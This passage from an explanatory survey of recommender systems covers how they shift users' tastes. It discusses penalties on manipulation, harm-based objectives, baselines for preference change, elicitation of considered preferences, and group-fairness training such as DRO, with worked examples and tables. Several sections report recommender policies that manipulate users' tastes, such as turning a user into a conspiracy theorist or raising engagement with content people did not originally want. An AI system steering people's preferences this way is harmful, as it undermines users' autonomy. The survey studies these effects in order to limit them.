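| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run policy without a penalty got the most engagement by giving people things they would not originally have wanted. The penalty prevented this but reduced the long-run policy's engagement by 30 per cent, a larger drop than the researchers' phrase "slightly lower" suggests. Engagement with the penalty was only 8 per cent lower than under an ordinary short-sighted system. The gains in the last two columns are less surprising, since the objective rewarded exactly those quantities.

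A real platform would have to train its policy on the learned model of users. The penalised policy did nearly as well when trained this way, with values of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. However, the learned model overestimated the value of the manipulative policy. Judged by tastes under random recommendations, that policy had an estimated value of 2.05 and a true value of −1.09. The penalised policy still ranked higher under the learned model, so the method looks more reliable for comparing policies than for certifying that one is safe.

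The penalty can also miss a loss of variety. The person in the earlier example initially wanted comedy half the time and drama the other half. By that taste, every mix of the two, including comedy alone, has a value of 0.5. An even random mix would leave the taste unchanged, so the other baseline also gives 0.5. So comedy alone still has the highest total, whatever the weights. Dean and Morgenstern's criterion would detect this narrowing because it compares the person's tastes rather than the value of what they watched.

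### Penalising harm instead of change

Some platforms may want to prevent only particular changes, such as a growing preference for violent material. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful content, although users can find it elsewhere. The platform maximises the probability of a click minus λ times the probability that the user chooses something harmful.

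If tastes are fixed, the penalty has no effect, however large λ is. Suppose a user accepts 80 per cent of recommendations, and 10 per cent of what they choose elsewhere is harmful. The probability of harm is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. Since the platform can't change the 10 per cent, it can reduce harm only by getting the user to accept more recommendations, which it was already trying to do.

When recommendations can change a user's tastes, maximising clicks may not minimise the probability of harm. Suppose an action film gets a click 80 per cent of the time but eventually raises the harmful share of the user's other choices to 20 per cent. A comedy gets a click 75 per cent of the time and lowers that share to 5 per cent. The probability of harm is then 4 per cent with the action film and 1.25 per cent with the comedy.

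Repeated retraining does not find the comedy, because at each round the platform treats the latest tastes as fixed and picks whatever gets the most clicks. Chee and colleagues prove that this process does not take λ into account and can end up arbitrarily far from the best policy. Adding a harm to the objective is therefore not enough if the platform still seeks only performative stability, because it also has to calculate how its choices will change its users.

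Chee and colleagues tested a method that does this. They estimated users' tastes from film ratings and simulated how those tastes changed. They counted a film as harmful if a parental guide rated it "severe" for violence, drugs or another category. For science fiction, their method reduced the probability of harm from 5.5 to 3.7 per cent compared with the retraining process, and raised the click rate from 74 to 81 per cent. For fantasy, the probability of harm stayed at 3.4 per cent and the click rate fell slightly, so the benefit depends on the catalogue.

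This approach deliberately steers people's tastes. That is easier to defend for graphic violence than for political content, where people disagree about what is harmful.

### Freezing a taste is also an influence

The main objection to stationary preferences is that people change their tastes for good reasons. They get older, learn things and make new friends. A policy that keeps their tastes fixed has to work against these changes.

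In the example with two programmes, suppose the user's friends get them interested in politics, and their taste moves 10 degrees towards the political show. The random mix still pulls their taste back towards the original. On average, each recommendation removes about 5 per cent of the remaining change, so half of the new interest is gone after 14 recommendations. A method designed to avoid manipulation would therefore undo a change that the platform did not cause.

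*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point with the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, Bob never wants to see conspiracy content, and afterwards he always does. Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest, the best policy by the same standard is to draw him back in. Periodically asking Bob what he wants may not help, because he may ask for more conspiracy content.

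Satisfying initial preferences can even change them. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he is.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. For a recommender, this could mean recommending nothing.

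The objection is strong against a rule that tastes must never change, but weaker against a limit on how much of the change comes from the platform. Such a limit requires a baseline for how people's tastes would have changed without the platform, or a way to find out which changes they welcome.

### What people want on reflection

Clicks are a poor guide to which preference changes people welcome. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, the choices people make, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) similarly models people as choosing content partly because it is tempting and partly because it enriches them. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural signals also correlate poorly with people's desires about their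 own desires, such as wishing to be less drawn to gossip.

Recommender systems can learn considered preferences by asking about them while people use the feed. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension that does this for YouTube Shorts. For example, if someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, the extension may suggest a preference for avoiding video games. It then removes and inserts videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm.

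In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those using the full system wanted to see 49 per cent of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20 per cent for those who had to set preferences and start the adjustment themselves. Users of the full system refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. The difference in feed quality came largely from the automatic adjustment, because people rarely started it by hand. The trial was small, and it measured whether feeds matched people's stated wishes, not whether their tastes changed.

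The way a platform asks users what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 per cent of participants preferred a feed based on an interview, and 29 per cent preferred the baseline feed. When people filled in a structured form instead, 33 per cent preferred the resulting feed and 28 per cent preferred the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found little support for the common worry that people would ask for an echo chamber. In the study, young adults arranged their own news feeds, which contained about as much content from the other political side as a feed designed to maximise engagement. The participants' feeds also differed from the engagement feed more than random orderings did, so engagement seems to be a particularly bad estimate of what these people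 would choose deliberately.

Asking people later whether they are happy with how they have changed raises a harder problem, because the change may have altered the standards they judge by. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would approve of what the system did to him. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) therefore combines later approval with other conditions, including a limit on how far the system may move a person's tastes from where a reference policy would have taken them, both in a single step and in total.

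The formula for the limit compares average tastes, so it can miss shifts to the extremes. Suppose tastes run from −1 to 1 and the reference policy leaves a person at 0. A policy that moves them to −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same average, so it passes, although it always makes the person extreme. A better limit would compare the whole range of possible outcomes.

Users can also protect their own tastes by clicking less. In the model from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), someone who gradually stops clicking returns to their original opinion but gets nothing from the service. Someone who cuts back just enough to keep their opinion from drifting past a chosen limit can still click at a moderate rate. Both approaches require users to notice the drift, and a platform might see only a drop in engagement and try harder to win them back.

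### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline determines which changes count as the platform's fault.

| Baseline | What it permits | What it forbids | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial tastes | Recommendations that leave tastes where they were | Any lasting change, including learning or recovery | Locks in earlier influence |
| Tastes under random content | Changes that the catalogue would cause by itself | Changes that need a planned sequence, such as a course | Depends on what the catalogue contains |
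| Tastes under a chronological feed | Changes due to the accounts a person follows | Extra changes due to ranking | An earlier algorithm may have influenced whom the person follows |
| Change the user approves in advance | A new interest the user asked for | Discoveries the user did not expect | People can't foresee everything they would value |
| Change the user approves afterwards | Welcome surprises | Changes the user regrets | Manipulation can produce approval |

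Random recommendations are less neutral than they seem. If four fifths of a catalogue is about crime, they mostly show everyone crime. In the model of Hązła and colleagues, random messages shown to everybody eventually split people into two opposite camps. If random recommendations are the safe baseline, a policy that prevented this split would count as a departure from it. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues originally based the baseline on a person who could see and consider all the available content, and they use random recommendations only as a practical substitute.

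A chronological feed has the advantage that platforms can actually offer it to a comparison group. But it still reflects an algorithm's past influence, because people keep following accounts the algorithm led them to, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

The right baseline also depends on the service. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, since its purpose is to change the student. They also point out that doing nothing is a poor baseline when addiction or discrimination is already shaping a person's tastes.

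For an entertainment or news feed, asking users in advance which changes they would approve of is probably the best starting point, because the system has not yet had the chance to influence their answers. A limit on the speed of change would protect people whose answers were vague, and a later survey could identify changes they regret. The survey should include people who have left, because they may have the most to regret.

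### Polarisation that already exists

A policy that fully meets the stationary criterion keeps each user's taste where it started, so a polarised population stays polarised. If half of the users have a taste of −0.8 and half have a taste of 0.8, the distance between the two groups doesn't change. The initial tastes may themselves be the result of years of recommendations, in which case meeting the criterion preserves the harm those recommendations did.

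Bringing the groups closer together would mean changing people's tastes, which the criterion forbids. A platform could still reduce hostility between the groups without trying to change what anyone likes, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X by showing people fewer hostile posts.

Keeping individual tastes stable does not prevent new polarisation either. Suppose a platform has 40 users on the left, 20 in the centre and 40 on the right, and its recommendations suit the centre badly. If the 20 centre users leave, the remaining users are split equally between left and right, although nobody's taste has changed.

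## Criteria that keep every group on the platform

A policy can leave everyone's taste unchanged and still drive away the people it serves badly, like the 20 users in the centre. To prevent this, a platform can judge each policy by how well it serves its worst-served group, not the average user. Hashimoto and colleagues propose this worst-group criterion and relate it to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a fair society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible.

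Suppose 80 per cent of users have a taste of +1 and the other 20 per cent have a taste of −1. The platform offers everyone the same position, and a user's loss is again the squared distance between that position and their taste.

| Criterion | Position offered | Loss at +1 | Loss at −1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.60 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Lowest average loss, with no group above 2 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
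| Lowest loss for the worst-served group | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The worst-group criterion cuts the smaller group's loss by more than half, but it makes the larger group's loss about six times as high.

### Protecting groups without knowing who is in them

A platform that doesn't know who belongs to which group can't calculate each group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues instead use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains for the worst case over all populations close to the observed one. Each of these populations contains the same people in different proportions. If w is the factor by which a population multiplies a person's share, the population's distance from the observed one is the average of (w − 1)² over everyone observed. This distance is the chi-squared divergence, and the populations within a chosen radius form a "chi-squared ball".

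Changing the mix from 80/20 to 60/40 multiplies the larger group's share by 0.75 and the smaller group's by 2. The distance is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 1², or 0.25. Training for the worst population within a radius of 0.25 moves the position from 0.6 to 0.2. A radius of 4 includes a population made up entirely of the smaller group, so the worst-case loss is at least that group's own loss. In general, a radius of 1/α − 1 covers any group whose share of users is α. Hashimoto and colleagues use (1/α − 1)², which is 16 here and larger than necessary.

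The platform doesn't have to search through these populations, because a "dual" formula gives the same worst-case loss:

the lowest value, over all thresholds η, of C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η

C is the square root of one plus the radius. (The paper doubles the radius in this formula, which fits a definition of the distance with an extra factor of one half.) At position 0.6, with a radius of 4 and a threshold of 1, the larger group's loss of 0.16 is below the threshold and counts as zero. The smaller group's loss exceeds the threshold by 1.56, so the average squared excess is 0.2 × 1.56², or about 0.49, and its square root is about 0.70. Multiplying this by C, which is √5, and adding the threshold gives 2.56. This is exactly the smaller group's loss, although the calculation never uses group membership.

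The platform can pick a loss threshold, ignore users below it and minimise the square of the amount by which each remaining user's loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 1, a user with a loss of 3 has four times as much influence on the model as a user with a loss of 1.5. This requires only a small change to ordinary training.

DRO can reweight only the people in the data. In the earlier example, where the platform shows everyone item A or item B, the even split is best under the worst-group criterion as long as fans of both items are present, whatever their numbers. Once all the fans of B have left, DRO can no longer give them any weight, and showing only A is best again.

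### Keeping a group's share above a floor

Serving a group better today protects it in future only if enough of its members stay. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group's share of users remains above a floor α_min if its retention is at least

1 − (1 − ν_max) × bₖ / (α_min × B)

where ν_max is an upper limit on every group's retention, bₖ is the number of newcomers to the group, and B is the total number of newcomers. The group's share of users and its share of newcomers must both start above the floor, and the platform can have at most B / (1 − ν_max) users.

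Suppose a platform has 500 users and gains 100 newcomers each round, 30 of them from a small group. If the group's share of users must not fall below a floor of 20 per cent, and no group keeps more than 80 per cent of its members, the small group must keep at least 70 per cent of its own. If it has 100 members, keeps 70 and gains 30, it still has 100. The other 400 users shrink to at most 320 and gain 70, so the group's share is at least 100/490, just above the floor. If only 21 of the newcomers joined the group, it would have to keep 79 per cent of its members, close to the 80 per cent maximum.

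DRO minimises the worst-case loss, but the minimum may still be too high to meet this condition. The condition is also hard to check, as Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on how retention responds to loss, which platforms rarely know.

### The simulated classifier and the autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on their simulated classifier, where one dividing line works well for both groups but ordinary training gradually produces a line that suits only one of them. They chose a threshold to protect groups with at least a fifth of the users. Accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent. Even when a group made up only 1 per cent of the data, DRO classified its members with 75 per cent accuracy.

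In another simulation, three groups had tastes at the corners of a triangle. With ordinary training, one group dominated in every stable outcome. With DRO, the only stable outcome was an equal mix.

The 1,000 responses in the autocomplete study covered ten systems. The researchers used five mixtures of tweets, containing between 10 and 90 per cent African-American English, and trained two systems on each, one in the ordinary way and one with DRO. Each system had fifty testers for each kind of English, who also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

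With DRO, median satisfaction for African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0, and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard American English. The researchers modelled these long-run figures because they did not observe anyone returning or leaving over several rounds. They estimated satisfaction and retention for mixtures between the five they had tested, then calculated how the two groups would grow or shrink.

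DRO also made the minority users more satisfied than the majority. Their comments suggest that people value a correct guess at slang more than one at a common word. The loss the system minimised was therefore an imperfect measure of satisfaction.

### What robust training costs the majority

When everyone has to share one position, protecting a small group can greatly reduce the total number of users. In the earlier example of repeated retraining, the platform ended up with 278 users at +1 and 53 at −1. Under the worst-group criterion, the platform would offer position 0, and each group would settle at 79 users. The smaller group would grow by about half, but the platform would lose more than half of its users overall.

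A personalised recommender can more easily serve both groups. Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, simulated ten rounds of recommending and retraining with film data. With average-loss training, the relevance of niche users' recommendations fell from 0.3 to 0.09, while the average across all users hardly changed. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) kept relevance steady for niche users. These users supplied about a third of the ratings, so a shortage of data does not fully explain why average-loss training served them badly.

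The version of DRO used by Wen and colleagues requires knowing which group each user belongs to. After each batch of data, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(step size × loss) and then rescales the weights. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 3 and 2, a step size of 0.01 gives the worse-served group 73 per cent of the weight after 100 batches. Losses in small groups vary a lot between batches, so the researchers also tested a "streaming" version that smooths them over time.

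Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, tested conditional value at risk (CVaR), a method that doesn't use groups and instead trains on the worst-served fraction of users in each batch. The table compares the streaming version and CVaR with ordinary training. The scores measure how well the system found items that users went on to choose. Wen and colleagues used a different score from Acharya and colleagues, so scores can be compared only within a row.

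| Test | Niche users, ordinary training | Niche users, robust training | Mainstream users, ordinary training | Mainstream users, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, films | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Wen and colleagues, books | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.129 | 0.139 |
| Acharya and colleagues, shopping | 0.232 | 0.244 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| Acharya and colleagues, films | 0.229 | 0.238 | 0.205 | 0.209 |

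Mainstream users' score fell by about 1 per cent at most, and in two of the tests it rose. In Acharya and colleagues' film test, however, neither of the changes shown was statistically significant. The comparison also slightly favours CVaR, because the researchers tried ten settings for it and kept the one with the best overall score, while ordinary training had no equivalent setting to tune.

Weighting users by the inverse of their group's size, which gives small groups more weight, worked much worse. In the same film test, it lowered the score for niche users from 0.229 to 0.190 and lowered the other groups' scores too. A group's size doesn't show how hard its members are to serve. On the book data, niche readers were the smallest group but got the best recommendations.

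These tests measured accuracy on past data, so they do not show that anyone would stay longer. Stronger fairness requirements may also reduce accuracy more. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) found that raising the weight on fairness beyond a certain point brought little further improvement and made accuracy fall much more steeply.

### Equal errors, minimum service and minimum exposure

Shashidhar and colleagues suggest equalising the recommender's error rates for popular and niche users, and report that this reduced popularity bias in their experiments. In their model, a group visits more often if the recommender guesses right more than half the time. If accuracy is the same for both groups and below half, reversing every guess raises it above half for both. The best recommender with equal error rates therefore keeps both groups, unless it does no better than chance.

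Equalising error rates can make one group worse off without helping the other. If the best hit rates a system can achieve are 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for another, it must lower the first to 0.4 to make them equal, whereas the worst-group criterion allows it to keep both. Equal error rates also don't equalise departures if people leave for reasons other than errors, as in Zhang and colleagues' model when rejection drives them away. Nor do they guarantee equal treatment in other respects. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that a system can be equally effective for two groups while recommending different kinds of items to each, which may reinforce stereotypes.

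A minimum service guarantee sets a limit on each group's loss, or a floor on its retention, and lets the platform optimise the average within that constraint. In the example at the start of this section, limiting every group's loss to 2 raises the average loss only from 0.64 to 0.67. But if the share who stay is exp(−loss), as in the earlier model, the smaller group's retention rises from just 8 to 14 per cent. A lenient guarantee adds little to the average loss but may not keep people on the platform, so the platform has to set it by how much service people need in order to stay.

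Jin and colleagues say that some fairness mechanisms, including standard DRO and penalties for differences in loss between groups, can stop retraining from converging. They propose alternatives that preserve convergence.

Small groups also depend on particular creators, who may stop posting if too few people see their work. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, study max-min fairness, which prioritises the worst-off groups of items, such as those from small sellers. They prove that a recommender can implement it by giving each group its own weight in training.

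Finding the right weights is difficult because recommenders learn from small batches of users. Suppose one batch gives jazz ten views and folk none, and the next does the reverse. Each genre gets ten views in total, but the worst-off genre in each batch gets none. Xu and colleagues update the weights in a way that keeps the resulting error within limits.

Spreading exposure more evenly across items can make recommendations much less accurate. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) reports results for three ways of reordering music recommendations from a standard system. The original lists scored 0.245 for accuracy and 0.042 for evenness of exposure on Jain's index, which is 1 when all items get equal exposure. One method barely changed either score. The other two raised evenness to 0.101 and 0.094 but cut accuracy to 0.181 and 0.119.

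A platform could also meet an exposure target by showing Welsh-language comedy to people who can't understand it. That would annoy those viewers without helping the fans. To protect the fans, the target has to count only views by people who want the content.

### Noise, tiny groups and sensitive data

DRO weights users by how far their loss exceeds a threshold, but some high losses come from errors or fake accounts. Suppose the threshold is 1, and 10 per cent of users are niche viewers with a loss of 2, 2 per cent are bots with a loss of 5, and everyone else is below the threshold. Each bot exceeds the threshold by 4 and each niche viewer by 1, so the bots get 8/18, or 44 per cent, of the influence on training. Standard protection against outliers would discard the highest losses, but in other data those might belong to the people the platform serves worst. Hashimoto and colleagues leave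 open whether an algorithm can both protect unknown minorities and resist fake accounts.

The platform also has to decide how small a group DRO should protect. Lowering the limit from 20 to 1 per cent of users raises Hashimoto and colleagues' radius from 16 to 9,801. On a platform with a million users, training would then guard against high losses among any 10,000 people, whether they shared a taste or had high losses by chance. Setting the limit higher avoids this but removes the guarantee for smaller groups. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the minorities DRO protects may differ from groups that have historically faced discrimination, and consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans or criminal justice.

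Naming the groups in advance solves some of these problems, but it can require sensitive data. Acharya and colleagues note that users often don't disclose attributes such as age or ethnicity, which data protection law also covers.

Even with labels, the right groups may not be obvious. In Acharya and colleagues' shopping data, the score for niche users rose from 0.212 to 0.216 when training used groups based on how popular people's choices were, to 0.224 with groups based on the length of people's histories, and to 0.228 with CVaR, which used no groups. CVaR is therefore a sensible default for training, but the platform still needs some information about groups to check who is leaving.

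### People who stay may still be badly served

Retention is an incomplete measure of welfare because people may stay for lack of an alternative. If only one video site has Welsh-language comedy, fans of that comedy may put up with the site's poor recommendations for years. A platform could also meet a retention target by making it hard to cancel.

If people could choose between algorithms, their staying would be better evidence that they are satisfied. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (Buhayh, 2025) describes simulations of a market with two recommendation algorithms, one for a general audience and one for a niche. Both the niche users and the creators who served them did better than with a single algorithm. Where people have no such choice, platforms need to combine retention targets with surveys and measures of service quality.

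### When protecting tastes and protecting groups conflict

In this example, a platform again offers everyone one position, with users at +1 and −1. A user stays with probability exp(−loss), and each round the taste of anyone who stays moves a tenth of the way towards that position.

Offering +1 leaves the tastes of users at +1 unchanged, but users at −1 have a loss of 4, so 98 per cent of them leave. Offering 0 treats the groups equally and keeps 37 per cent of each in the first round, but it also pulls their tastes together. After ten rounds, the remaining original users have tastes of about 0.35 and −0.35.

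No position satisfies both criteria. To keep at least a third of each group in the first round, the position must be within 0.05 of zero, and any such position changes everyone's taste. A group's taste stays fixed only if the platform offers exactly what that group likes, which drives the other group away.

A retention target rewards the change in tastes, because the remaining users' retention rises from 37 to 89 per cent as their tastes converge on 0. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) uses a decision-maker's ability to steer a population as a way to make outcomes fairer between groups. This may be welcome if it means helping people gain skills, but a stationary-preferences criterion forbids steering their tastes.

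As with items A and B, the conflict disappears if the platform can tell the groups apart. In this case, telling them apart also leaves everyone's taste unchanged. The conflict remains for anything all users must share, such as a common front page.

| Criterion | Does it prevent polarisation or narrowing of tastes? | Does it prevent exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Performative stability, including stable mixtures | No | No |
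| Performative optimality | No | No |
| Dynamic stability | No | No |
| Stationary preferences | Yes, for individual users who stay | No |
| Penalty on a specific harm | Only for the harm it names | No |
| Lowest loss for the worst-served group, including DRO | No, and it may pull different tastes together | Yes, if the group is still present and large enough, and the lowest achievable loss is low enough for people to stay |
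| Equal error rates | No | Only if errors cause departures and service is good enough |
| Minimum retention for each group | No | Yes, for the groups it names, if the platform can meet the target |
| Minimum exposure for content | Partly, by keeping varied content available | Partly, by keeping the creators a group depends on |
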